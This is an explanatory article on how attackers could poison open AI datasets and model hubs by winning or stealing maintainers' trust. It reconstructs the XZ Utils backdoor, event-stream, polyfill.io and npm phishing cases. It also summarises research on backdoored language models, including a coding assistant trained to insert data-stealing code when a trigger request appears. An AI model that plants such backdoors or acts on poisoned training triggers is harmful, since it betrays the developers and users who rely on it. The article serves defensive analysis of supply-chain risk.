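# Social engineering of the maintainers of open datasets, model hubs and evaluation suites as a route to poisoning AI

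## What does it mean to poison an AI system through the people who maintain its data?

An AI model learns its behaviour from examples. Developers of language models gather millions of pieces of text, code and written conversation. Much of this material comes from public datasets, which university groups, companies or volunteers assemble and post online for anyone to train on. Developers also share finished model files this way, along with evaluation suites, which are collections of test questions with the scoring code and settings for measuring a model. Often only a few people decide what goes into such a resource.

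Poisoning means altering training data or model files so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes a case in which researchers added malicious records, at a rate of 8%, to a dataset for predicting how much of the blood thinner warfarin a patient needs. This changed the predicted dose by about 75% for half of the patients. Some poisoning produces a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen input, called the trigger. In *The H-Elena Trojan Virus to Infect Model Weights*, Tejedor, Zuheros and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant that answers everyday programming questions competently but inserts data-stealing code when someone asks for help with a web form.

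An attacker can try to place bad data directly or go through the people in charge of the data. A maintainer has the authority to accept changes to a shared project and publish its releases, while a contributor can only propose changes. Infiltration means gaining a maintainer's authority by doing useful work and winning trust, with the aim of abusing that authority. A well-documented case from ordinary software is the attack on XZ Utils, a compression library widely used on Linux systems. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) traces the 2.6 years of the attack, which ended in a backdoor (hidden access for the attacker).

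No one has publicly confirmed such a takeover of a major AI dataset. The documented cases so far are infiltrations of software projects, tampering with AI training data by outsiders, and experiments in which researchers poisoned their own models. The claim that an infiltrator could do to a dataset what one did to XZ Utils rests on an analogy, though a fairly natural one.

### The path of one training example

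*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a public dataset of the same name, a collection of chats for training AI assistants that more than 13,500 volunteers built through a website. A volunteer who writes an answer controls little beyond its wording. Other volunteers score it, rank it against other answers and may flag it as spam, and several flags remove it automatically. Volunteer moderators can delete the answer, or everything its writer has submitted, at their discretion. To find troublemakers, they use a page called the Trollboard, which ranks users by the complaints and down-votes against them.

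These checks work better against vandals than against patient attackers, who would write good answers and gain standing on the site. Good answers earned points and levels, and the team considered giving veterans preferential access to the more engaging tasks. A small number of "power users" also wrote a significant share of the dataset. Kilcher and colleagues raise this as a possible source of bias, but it also gave a few accounts a great deal of influence over the text.

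Next the maintainers export the messages and publish a release, which here contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages with 461,292 quality ratings. Whoever prepares the files could alter any message or rating after the volunteers and moderators have finished checking them. Some datasets also keep growing. *Aya Dataset* (2024) documents a multilingual collection by volunteers and sets out a plan for periodic updates from further contributions, so somebody would have to keep accepting and publishing new material. Its data card, a fact sheet for users, records the platform, the collection dates and the version number. The card is a modest start on provenance, a checkable record of where a file came from, who changed it and how it was made, but readers have to take most of the card's entries on trust.

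The OpenAssistant team put its dataset on Hugging Face, a model hub where people publish and download models and datasets. Nvidia, the chip maker, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), the announcement by Nvidia's chief executive, lists more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI, according to a Reuters report that Stan (2026) relayed in October in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. The deal has not closed, and Nvidia is aiming for the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*). A change of owner would not by itself change who may edit a given dataset.

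Poisoning a dataset through its maintainers depends on commit access, the permission to change a project's files directly. Anyone with commit access to a dataset on a hub can replace a volunteer's answer with a different one, and so could the hub's staff or an intruder in its systems. Users can protect themselves against later changes by downloading a pinned revision, which is one exact version of the dataset, but this doesn't help if the attacker made the change before that version came out.

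A developer may then reuse the dataset. *Tulu 3* (2024) is a recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. Its developers collected public datasets for the skills they wanted, dropped some that they judged weaker than newer ones, and published their selection. The Allen Institute for AI later took OpenAssistant questions from that selection for the Think version of its Olmo 3 models. A second group of people therefore held a copy of the volunteer's text and could change it. An edit to the original after the copy was made would not have reached Olmo 3 Think, but an edit to the copy could have, and the original volunteers were unlikely to look there.

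The developers handled the volunteer's answer differently in the two versions of the model. For Olmo 3 Think, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), they kept the question and had another model, DeepSeek R1, write a new answer, which would have removed any poison in the old one. For Olmo 3 Instruct, they used 7,132 OpenAssistant prompts and replaced answers from older models such as GPT-3.5, but the paper describes no such replacement for answers written by people. OpenAssistant supplies about 0.3% of the roughly 2.15 million prompts in that training stage, and Aya supplies 99,987, or about 4.6%. The stage draws on 22 named sources, several of which the developers made themselves. The number of datasets on a hub, half a million, is therefore a poor guide to exposure, since an attacker interested in this model would have cared about a couple of dozen at most.

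The developers are the last people who can change or discard the example. They filtered out off-topic requests, text that overlapped with their tests, and material with unclear licences, excessive repetition or mentions of other model makers. None of these filters checks whether a fluent, relevant, properly licensed example has a hidden purpose. The developers also compared the scores of trial mixtures on an evaluation suite before choosing the final one. The people who maintain an evaluation suite can therefore affect which training data a developer keeps without editing any of it.

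### Three ways to reach the data

An outsider can tamper with a dataset without holding any position in the project. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker could buy expired web domains that a dataset still points to, or edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy is made. At the time, they knew of no real-world poisoning of a web-scale dataset.

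There is now some evidence of outside tampering in practice. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tracked the output of tools that opponents of AI training run on their websites. A crawler tarpit traps the programs that collect web pages in an endless maze of generated text, while a data-poisoning service feeds them readable text and code with deliberate errors. The study found 564 documents from such tools in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers draw on, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a released training dataset. It did not show an effect on any finished model, and a single page in FineWeb is very little. The filters' poor performance is more worrying. About two thirds of the code samples from the poisoning service contained fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% of all the samples passed a public filtering procedure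 for code, compared with 95.0% of genuine code.

Outsiders also have other options in theory. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) describes a scenario in which someone downloads an open scientific dataset, alters it and uploads the altered copy for AI research agents to find. *AI Integrity* (2026) notes that some of the data used in later training stages is also public, and that users might shift a model by provoking bad answers and rewarding them with a "thumbs up".

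In credential theft, the attacker goes further and steals a maintainer's password, login session or token (a string of characters that a program uses instead of a password), then acts under the maintainer's name. *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* (2022), which sorts 107 ways of slipping malicious code into shared software, describes the takeover of package maintainers' accounts as the second most common method, after typosquatting (publishing a malicious package under a name that closely resembles a popular one). However, the real maintainer may notice a release they did not make.

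In infiltration, the attacker becomes a maintainer with the project's agreement, so the malicious release comes from someone who is expected to make releases. *DevPhish* (2024), a survey of social engineering against software developers, lists infiltration as a separate method and gives the example of event-stream, a JavaScript package with 1.9 million weekly downloads. An infiltrator may use sockpuppets, which are false identities that pose as independent people. For example, one person might pose as a newcomer and also run three other accounts that praise the newcomer's work and ask the project to promote the newcomer.

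Security models tend to separate outsiders from insiders, but an infiltrator starts as one and becomes the other. The *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains* excludes existing maintainers and covers attackers who start without any privileges, including those who use social engineering to obtain a maintainer's privileges. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker violates the system's access rules. Ordinary poisoning does not violate them, because the attacker behaves like any other user, as people did when they taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to repeat the abuse they sent it. Tampering with a model on its way to the user does violate them. A trusted maintainer who publishes a poisoned dataset has as much power as someone who tampers with a model, but the access logs show no violation.

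### What follows if a maintainer is dishonest

Carlini and colleagues describe many large image datasets as lists that pair the web address of each image with a caption or label. The maintainer publishes the list, and users download the images themselves. The attacker in the study can change the content at some of these addresses. Carlini and colleagues assume that "all maintainers, curators and downloaders behave honestly", which they say means the attacker cannot alter the captions or labels, or add or remove addresses.

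The best-known study of how poison gets into web-scale data leaves out corrupt maintainers, which is a large gap. The choice was sensible, because the study was meant to test whether an unskilled attacker with little money and no inside knowledge could poison a real dataset. A positive answer would have been much less interesting if the attack had needed a corrupt maintainer.

Without the assumption, an attacker can do more. A hostile maintainer can rewrite captions, add pairs, and delete clean examples that would otherwise compete with the poisoned ones. The maintainer can also point the list at any address, so there is no need to find an expired domain. Some earlier laboratory work on poisoning let the attacker alter both images and captions, which a maintainer could do but the domain buyer in Carlini and colleagues' study cannot. Results from that earlier work that seem to overstate what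 an outside attacker could achieve may therefore be about right for a maintainer.

Defences against outsiders may not work against a hostile maintainer. To guard against domain buyers, the study recommends that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of each item, a short fingerprint computed from its content, so that users can tell whether an image has changed since the maintainer indexed it. But a hostile maintainer can compute the hash from the poisoned image, and every user's check will pass. For Wikipedia, the study proposes a delay before each copy so that trusted moderators can undo bad edits, which also depends on the moderators being trustworthy.

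In April 2025, Tejedor and colleagues included dishonest maintainers in a list of ways to spread their infected coding assistant. They reasoned that an attacker who releases a new model or dataset has to attract users, whereas an established model or dataset already has them. They wrote that an attacker could alter a model, library or dataset already in use "simply by earning the trust" of the people who maintain it, and cited XZ Utils as an example. "Simply" understates the effort, since the XZ Utils attack took more than two years. Their experiments tested whether a model would learn the malicious behaviour from its training data, and in the baseline run it had done so at 21 of 30 checkpoints. They did not test whether a community would let a stranger in or whether its members would spot the change, and XZ Utils is their only evidence for that part of the argument.

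They also give two reasons why the comparison with software may be weaker for datasets than for model files. People can read the text in a dataset but can make little sense of the numbers inside a trained model. Developers also usually mix data from many sources, so clean answers to the same questions may cancel the poisoned ones, whereas malicious code in a library runs as written wherever its conditions are met. A poisoned answer in OpenAssistant would have had to get past the Olmo 3 developers' filters and then compete with some two million other examples, and the developers would have discarded it when making the Think version.

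## How did one contributor win control of XZ Utils?

XZ Utils is a set of tools for compressing files and a code library, liblzma, that lets other programs do the same. Lasse Collin designed the file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, then maintained the project largely alone and without pay while Linux distributions such as Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu came to rely on it. A distribution is a complete operating system that volunteers or a company assemble from many separate projects. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending Collin small improvements. In February 2024 Jia Tan, by then a fellow maintainer, published a release with a backdoor that would have let the attacker run commands on other people's servers without logging in.

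### Help and complaints

Jia Tan's first patch (a proposed change to a project's files) reached the XZ Utils mailing list on 29 October 2021 and added a settings file for text editors. In *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), Google researcher Russ Cox used public emails and project records to reconstruct what followed. He found nothing wrong with the next few patches, even in hindsight. Collin accepted one in February 2022. Jia Tan was also active elsewhere. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches across several projects, so anyone who looked up the name would have found a busy programmer.

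In late April 2022 a newcomer to the mailing list, "Jigar Kumar", began complaining that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting. Collin had already accepted four others. *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, published on the security company Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, reproduces six of Kumar's emails, the last dated 22 June. On 19 May a second newcomer, "Dennis Ens", asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ. Collin apologised for being slow and wrote that he had too little time for the project. He added that Jia Tan, who had been helping him privately, might take on a bigger role.

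On 7 June Kumar wrote that the project would make no progress until it had a new maintainer, and that the current one had "lost interest". Collin denied this, but said that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". On 21 June Ens offered a line of sympathy, then told him that "the community desires more" and asked why he didn't pass the project on. On 29 June Collin described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

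Kumar and Ens were probably sockpuppets. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World's Biggest Backdoor Hack* describes complainants who left no trace online outside these exchanges. Some of the accounts used Proton Mail, an encrypted email service, with keys created on the day of their first post or a few days before. The addresses may have been older, since users can generate new keys. Securelist reported similar spelling and grammar mistakes in the emails of Kumar, Ens and Jia Tan. None of this proves that one person or group ran all three accounts.

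It is also hard to say how much the complaints achieved. Cox thinks they were meant to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control, and that "it worked". But Collin first mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the harshest emails arrived. By then, Kumar had written only in April and Ens had asked a fairly mild question. The later emails may have sped up a handover that Jia Tan's private help had already made likely, but outsiders can't check this because Jia Tan's private conversations with Collin have never been made public.

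### Taking over the work

In September 2022, Jia Tan was already telling the mailing list what the next major release would contain. On 30 December, 14 months after sending a first patch, Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly into the project. Cox treats this merge as the first public proof of commit access.

*Wolves in the Repository*, by Piotr Przymus and Thomas Durieux, is the most detailed study of this period. They gathered 1,020 commits (recorded changes to the project's files), 2,944 events from its pages on the code-hosting site GitHub, and 307 mailing-list messages. They used a program to sort the 91,263 changed lines into code, documentation, tests and translations, and labelled the conversations by hand. In 2022 Jia Tan mostly wrote code. In 2023 the work shifted to maintenance: translations, the build system, automated testing, announcements, and answering strangers' questions,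 which Jia Tan did more than Collin. Jia Tan wrote more code again in early 2024. Only eight commits were malicious, all from 2024.

Over the whole period, Jia Tan contributed more documentation and translation than code, though a count of changed lines probably exaggerates the difference, since a translation file can be very long and take little thought. Przymus and Durieux suspect that Jia Tan produced some of the translations with automatic tools, because they covered so many languages. Still, this work kept Jia Tan's name in the project's records week after week and gave reviewers little to argue about. Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make such credibility easier to build.

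They say the attack lasted 2.6 years, but the dates they give, 29 October 2021 and 28 March 2024, are two years and five months apart. Several of their other dates differ from Cox's.

| Event | Cox | Przymus and Durieux |
|---|---|---|
| Jia Tan joins or creates the project's GitHub organisation | 28 October 2022 | 12 December 2022 |
| The contact address changes | 30 November 2022 | 12 December 2022 |
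| Jia Tan makes a first release | 18 March 2023 | 13 December 2022 |
| First backdoor commit | 23 February 2024 | 22 January 2024 |

Cox writes that somebody added Jia Tan to the project's GitHub organisation, the shared account that owns its pages on the site, while Przymus and Durieux write that Jia Tan created the organisation and so owned it from the start. Their descriptions of how the contact address changed also differ, but may refer to separate changes. Cox writes that Collin replaced his personal address with one that forwarded to both maintainers. Przymus and Durieux write that Jia Tan put a personal address into the form for reporting problems. Either way, bug reports now reached Jia Tan.

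Collin's notes help with the other two rows. After the attack, he reviewed Jia Tan's commits one by one and published his comments on the website of Tukaani, the group of projects that includes XZ. According to these notes, Jia Tan signed the version label for the March 2023 release, 5.4.2, but Collin built and signed the release archive, the package of files that distributions download. Jia Tan built the archives from 5.4.3 onwards. Collin dates a first preparatory commit for the backdoor to January 2024 and the malicious files to February, so the two timelines' start dates probably refer to different commits.

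Jia Tan also quietly took over other channels. In March 2023, OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically tests open-source software for bugs, began sending its reports to Jia Tan's address. In January 2024, the project's website moved to GitHub, where Jia Tan could edit it. In *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024), a statement under his user name, Collin explains that only he could still access the main Tukaani website and the original copy of the code. Access to these was unnecessary for an attacker who could publish releases.

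### Where the attacker hid the backdoor

The target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not use liblzma itself, but Debian, Fedora and several other distributions modify it to report to systemd, the program that starts and stops services. The systemd library used for this loaded liblzma, so code from a compression library ran inside the login program. Distributions such as Arch and Gentoo do not make this modification, so the backdoor could not reach logins there.

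When someone logs in with a cryptographic key, OpenSSH calls a function that checks their signature. The backdoor replaced that function with its own code. Anyone with the attacker's private key could send a command, and the server would run it before checking who they were. Everyone else logged in as usual, but slightly more slowly.

To swap the function, the malicious code had to run before the system locked the relevant part of memory against changes. It could do this through "ifunc", a feature that lets a library choose, as a program starts, which version of a function suits the computer's processor. In June 2023 "Hans Jansen", otherwise unknown, proposed using ifunc in XZ Utils for a small gain in speed. Collin reworked the proposal and Jia Tan merged it. Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the change was a genuine improvement. However, in March 2024 someone using the same name asked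 Debian to adopt the backdoored release, which makes an innocent explanation much harder to believe.

The attacker still needed to get the code past anyone reading the project's public files. The answer was to split it into two parts.

Jia Tan put most of the backdoor into two test files. A compression library needs sample files to test itself on, including damaged ones that it should reject. These are binary files, which a person cannot read by opening them. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the project had warned in its notes that many of them were made by hand and had no readable source, so the ones Jia Tan added on 23 February 2024 did not look unusual. Freund (2024) remarks in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the email that disclosed the attack, that no test in release 5.6.0 used the files. According to Collin's notes, however, the test script picks up files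 by the pattern of their names, so adding the files was enough to make it try to decompress them.

The test files were harmless on their own. The second part, a script that extracted the code from them, was in the release archive but not in the public source. Differences between the two were normal because XZ Utils, like many older projects, adds automatically generated build scripts to each archive so that users do not need the tools that make them. Jia Tan altered one of these scripts so that, when a distribution built the library from the archive, the script inserted the extracted code into the compiled library.

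According to *Build Code is Still Code* (2026), a developer would ordinarily expect compiling to read only source code and produce a program, and testing to read the test files and produce a report. In XZ Utils, the test files supplied part of the program. Someone who read all the source code in the public project, or built the library from it, would have missed the attack.

The script acted only when someone was building a Debian or Fedora-style package for a common type of processor with a particular set of tools. Freund suspected that the attacker included the packaging condition to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce.

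### Five weeks in circulation

Jia Tan published version 5.6.0 on 24 February 2024. Debian added it to its development version two days later, and on 27 February Jia Tan started emailing a Fedora developer to have it included in Fedora 40.

Then two things went wrong for the attacker. On 29 February a programmer who was trimming systemd's dependencies proposed that its library load liblzma only when needed. The change would have cut the backdoor's route into OpenSSH, and the systemd project accepted it on 5 March. On 4 March developers also began seeing errors that the backdoor caused in Valgrind, a tool that checks programs for memory faults.

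Jia Tan dealt with the errors in public, as a conscientious maintainer would. Jia Tan first made a supposed fix that had nothing to do with the cause. The next day Jia Tan replaced the two test files, saying the new ones would be easier to reproduce, and released version 5.6.1, which contained a repaired backdoor. The new version also stopped the errors, which gave people a legitimate reason to upgrade.

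On 25 March Hans Jansen asked Debian to update to version 5.6.1. Within a day or so two more accounts had written in support, one welcoming the fix for the Valgrind problem. A Debian contributor, Thorsten Glaser, objected that an outsider should not be bringing in a whole new version, and asked whether the package's regular maintainer was still active and well. The next day, 27 March, one of the accounts replied that fixing the errors mattered more than a policy debate, and Debian updated to 5.6.1. On 28 March Jia Tan asked Ubuntu to do the same.

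Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, had meanwhile noticed that logins on his Debian test system were using too much processing power. A login attempt that should have failed after about 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He had also seen Valgrind errors, and he traced both problems to the liblzma library. He at first assumed that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but then found that the project's own releases contained the backdoor. He alerted Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day.

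Freund wrote that he was not a security researcher, and he had not been looking for an attack. He found the backdoor because it was slow when searching the computer's memory. He might not have noticed it if the code had been better written. By then, the releases had reached mainly test and pre-release versions of the distributions, including the Fedora 40 beta.

The attack's timing has two possible explanations. Przymus and Durieux point to Red Hat's next commercial release, due at the end of April, and a Debian release near the same time. An attacker who wanted the backdoor in both releases would have had to act in early spring. Cox relays security researcher Kevin Beaumont's suggestion that the attacker rushed because they knew about the coming change to systemd, which developers had mentioned in late January. Both explanations may be true, and a rush would also help explain the errors.

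### Who was behind it

As of July 2026, nobody had publicly identified the attacker, Jia Tan, and there were no confirmed reports of widespread exploitation, according to FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'*.

Early attempts to identify the attacker relied on the time zones that the project's records store with each commit. These are poor evidence, since anyone can set a computer's clock to any zone. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 676 of Jia Tan's commits in the zone that covers China and several other places in Asia, ten in a zone five hours behind it, and four in a zone six hours behind it. The exceptions might have been slips that revealed where Jia Tan really lived, but two days later Colomar reported a mistake: the recent commits in the group of four seemed to carry Collin's time zone, because Jia Tan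 had reprocessed some of Collin's work. Collin gives similar everyday explanations in his notes. In one case that others had found suspicious, he and Jia Tan had agreed to record joint work under his name.

Securelist sets out three possibilities. A small team may have run the whole operation, or one person may have played all the parts. Alternatively, Jia Tan may have been a genuine contributor whom others manipulated in early 2024, and Kumar and Ens may have been unrelated people who happened to be rude. The malicious commits came at hours when Jia Tan did not usually work, which might fit the third possibility, but Securelist notes that a rush or a second team member would explain the hours just as well.

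The third possibility requires too many coincidences. Jansen's preparatory change came in June 2023, well before early 2024, and Jansen then reappeared to promote the result. Freund also considered whether someone had broken into Jia Tan's computer, but thought this less likely because Jia Tan had discussed the false fixes on several mailing lists over some weeks. The evidence favours a planned infiltration, but it cannot establish how many people took part, who, if anyone, paid them, or which servers they wanted to enter.

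Collin may know more than Przymus and Durieux, who had no access to his private exchanges with Jia Tan or to the project's full chat history. They also warn that hindsight makes ordinary behaviour look sinister. Collin has been writing an article on how the backdoor got into the releases, but it was still unfinished in August 2026.

### Why it worked

Five conditions made the attack possible, though the evidence for them is uneven.

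XZ Utils had a single exhausted maintainer and a small community, with about ten active people on its chat channel. Development had nearly stalled before Jia Tan appeared. Help was available in principle, since 322 people took part in the project's discussions and code after the backdoor's disclosure, and a long-term contributor to both XZ Utils and the Gentoo distribution became the project's second maintainer.

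The second tactic was manufactured demand for help, and its effect on Collin is the least certain. The case that it had an effect is stronger at Debian, where a contributor had raised a sensible objection and the accounts' complaints about a real bug gave people a reason to disregard the objection.

The attacker also earned trust through dull work, which is very difficult to tell from honest enthusiasm. Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, compared the records of XZ Utils with those of 19 other projects that systemd depends on. Jia Tan had written 17.4% of all commits to XZ Utils while being present for only 12.5% of its history, and had merged 24 of their own proposals without review, starting ten months after their first commit. A search for relative newcomers who merged their own work unreviewed narrowed 1,996 people to four, including Jia Tan, but Nealon judged the other three to be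 legitimate. One of those three had started merging unreviewed work after two months and had done so 43 times. That person had taken over a project after meeting its previous maintainer in person.

Collin did check Jia Tan's work. According to his notes, he fixed a memory leak in Jia Tan's code, reverted a change he disliked and caught errors in the chat. The notes also show some fatigue. When Jia Tan wanted to add features that Collin considered useless, Collin wrote that Jia Tan "kept insisting on them so eventually I gave in". Those features were harmless, but the episode suggests how persistence could wear down a careful but tired reviewer.

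Collin's care did not protect against the fourth condition, files nobody reads. He knew the program better than anyone, so he could judge Jia Tan's code line by line, but he could not judge a damaged test file that way because it was supposed to look like nonsense.

The last condition was a release step that nobody routinely checked. Collin had checked one of Jia Tan's earlier archives. Before version 5.4.5 came out, he noticed that its files carried the wrong ownership details, as if Jia Tan had used the wrong command to build it. Jia Tan would not admit to the mistake, so Collin built his own copy, compared the two, found no other difference and let the release go ahead. His later review confirmed that this archive and Jia Tan's other earlier ones were clean. The same comparison on 5.6.0 would have revealed the altered script, but he might have mistaken it for one of the harmless differences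 that different versions of the build tools cause.

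## How else have attackers gained a maintainer's authority?

Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils for more than two years before publishing the backdoor. Other attackers have gained the same authority much faster. One asked to take over a popular package whose maintainer had lost interest and got control within weeks, and a company bought a web service that many thousands of sites relied on. In the best-known cases of 2025 and 2026, attackers mostly tricked maintainers into giving up their logins or stole keys from the systems that publish software.

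### A handover on request

event-stream is a JavaScript package for handling data that arrives piece by piece. In 2018 developers downloaded it about two million times a week from npm, the main registry (a site that distributes packages) for JavaScript. Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*, reconstruct how its creator, Dominic Tarr, lost control of it. Between 5 August and 4 September 2018, a user called right9ctrl offered to help maintain the package and to add a feature that someone had suggested three years earlier. Tarr accepted and gave right9ctrl the right to publish new versions.

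*Popular NPM Package Compromised* (2018) quotes a comment in which Tarr later explained, "He emailed me and said he wanted to maintain the module." Tarr had not used the package for years and got nothing from maintaining it. In his *statement on event-stream compromise* (2018), he added that npm developers had long shared publishing rights with other contributors, and that right9ctrl had looked like someone trying to help.

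right9ctrl began with small, harmless changes, such as better examples and an updated introduction. On 9 September right9ctrl made event-stream depend on a second package, flatmap-stream, which supplied the new feature. That package was still clean, so a reviewer who checked the change that day would have found nothing wrong. On 5 October a new version of flatmap-stream came out with malicious code inside, and event-stream's settings accepted newer versions automatically. By then right9ctrl had removed the dependency from event-stream's latest version, 4.0.0, so anyone reading the current code would have seen no trace of it. Many projects still asked for version 3, however, and kept receiving the release that pulled in flatmap-stream.

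The attacker wanted to rob users of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet. The malicious code was encrypted with the text of Copay's package description as the key, so it could not be decrypted in any other project. Inside Copay, it looked for accounts holding more than 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and sent their private keys to a server in Malaysia. Copay at first said it had released no affected versions to the public. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), Copay later confirmed that the code was in versions 5.0.2 to 5.1.0.

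Jia Tan later used two of the same tricks. right9ctrl hid the encrypted code in a file disguised as test data, and the package on npm differed from the code on the project's public page. npm did not require the two to match, according to *The event-stream vulnerability* from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source projects. This attack was also discovered by accident, because the malicious code used an outdated function that made another tool print a warning. One developer reported the warning on 29 October, and another raised the alarm about event-stream on 20 November. npm removed flatmap-stream on 26 November, 52 days after the malicious version appeared.

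event-stream only just counts as an infiltration. In the order of events that Arvanitis and colleagues give, the useful work came after Tarr had handed over the publishing rights, so it cannot have persuaded him to do so. A polite offer was enough.

### Buying a trusted project

polyfill.io was a service that supplied scripts to help old web browsers cope with newer features. Website owners did not usually keep their own copy of the script. Each visitor's browser fetched it from polyfill.io, so whoever owned that address could change the code on every site at once.

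In February 2024 the company Funnull bought the polyfill.io domain and the project's GitHub account. Andrew Betts, who had created the original service, publicly urged site owners to remove the script. In June the security company Sansec reported that polyfill.io was sending malicious code through more than 100,000 websites and redirecting some visitors on phones to betting sites. The US Treasury sanctioned Funnull in May 2025, mainly over its role in investment scams. It also accused Funnull of buying and altering a code repository that web developers used.

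Funnull bought a service that site owners already trusted, so it did not have to earn their trust itself. Although the sale was public and a credible person had warned about it, a very large number of sites were still loading the script four months later. In Carlini and colleagues' study, the buyer acquires domains that their owners have abandoned. Someone who buys a live project also gets its users, and those who always fetch the latest version have no protection against malicious changes.

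### Attempts that failed

About two weeks after Freund disclosed the XZ backdoor, two organisations that support open-source software warned of similar approaches elsewhere. In *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert*, Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam describe a series of similar emails, sent under different names, to the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts 35 JavaScript projects. Whoever sent them urged the foundation to fix critical vulnerabilities in one popular project, without saying which, and asked for maintainer status despite having done little for the project. The foundation gave no sender access. Its staff noticed a similar pattern at two popular projects that it does not host, and alerted those projects' leaders and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA.

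The security writer Bruce Schneier concluded in *Other Attempts to Take Over Open Source Projects* (Schneier on Security, 2024) that XZ was "not unique", but the alert is weak evidence for that. It does not name the projects or reproduce the emails, and nobody got far enough to plant code. The senders applied pressure, as Kumar and Ens had, but had not done the patient work that made Jia Tan a believable candidate. They may have been attackers or people who wanted a famous project on their CVs.

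The near miss at F-Droid, an app store for open-source Android software, resembles XZ more closely. Hans-Christoph Steiner, one of its maintainers, described it publicly in April 2024, several years after it happened. A new contributor offered an improvement to the store's search function that users had often requested and the maintainers had not had time to write. Other unfamiliar accounts pressed the maintainers to accept it. During review, the maintainers found that it would have opened an SQL injection hole, a flaw that lets someone run database commands by typing them into a search box. Steiner suspected a deliberate attempt, but SQL injection is also a very common beginner's mistake, so the pressure from strangers is better evidence of bad intent. Even if this was an attack, the contributor was trying to get one bad change accepted and had not gained a maintainer's authority.

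In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tried something similar as an experiment. They used false names to send a few patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Each patch appeared to fix a small bug but was designed to introduce a security flaw. They argued in *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* (2021) that this method could work, and said they had stepped in before any flawed patch reached the kernel. After more faulty patches arrived from the same research group in April 2021, the senior kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the university.

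The dispute was about consent. Wu and Lu said they had tested a review process, and the university's ethics board had decided that the work was not research on human subjects. Kernel developers replied that the reviewers were people who had not agreed to take part and had spent time on patches sent in bad faith. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then re-examined 435 patches from the university and found most of them correct. It also concluded that reviewers had caught or ignored every deliberately flawed patch, although the researchers had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same small test.

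Either way, the test provides little evidence about infiltration, because Wu and Lu wrote as strangers and never asked for commit access. Better evidence is hard to get, since anyone measuring how readily dataset maintainers hand authority to strangers would have to deceive those maintainers and would face the same objection.

### Deceiving a maintainer for a day or a fortnight

Credential theft often begins with social engineering too. The attacker persuades the maintainer to type a code or install a program, and the maintainer does not realise that doing so gives the attacker control.

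Josh Junon maintains chalk and debug, two small JavaScript packages that an enormous amount of other software uses. On 8 September 2025 he received an email that seemed to come from npm, asking him to update his two-factor authentication, which requires a one-time code as well as a password at login. He was on his phone, rushing through chores, and followed the link to a copy of npm's site, where he entered his password and code. The attackers used them to log in to the real site as him. Junon publicly admitted the mistake the same day, writing "Not like me; have had a stressful week" in a post quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source Community Thwarts Massive npm Supply Chain Attack* (2025).

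The attackers published malicious versions of 18 packages that together had around 2.6 billion downloads a week. Eriksen, a security researcher who alerted Junon and later interviewed him, relays an estimate that people downloaded the malicious versions about 2.6 million times (*We Got Lucky*, 2025). The code tried to steal cryptocurrency through web browsers and did little else. Junon was locked out of his account for nearly 12 hours and could reach npm only through a public help form.

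According to the interview, the chalk team invited Junon to become a maintainer after he contributed fixes, and earlier maintainers passed debug on to him. An infiltrator would try to follow the same path. Projects have promoted honest volunteers this way for years, and it usually works well.

The attack on axios, a package for sending web requests that has more than 100 million downloads a week, took more preparation. The package's lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, described the deception in a post-mortem in April 2026. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted him and invited him to a workspace on Slack, a group-messaging service. The workspace had the company's branding, what looked like its LinkedIn posts, and profiles for its staff and for other open-source maintainers. The attackers then arranged a video meeting with what seemed to be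 several people. During the meeting, Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers remote control of the computer and, through it, his npm login.

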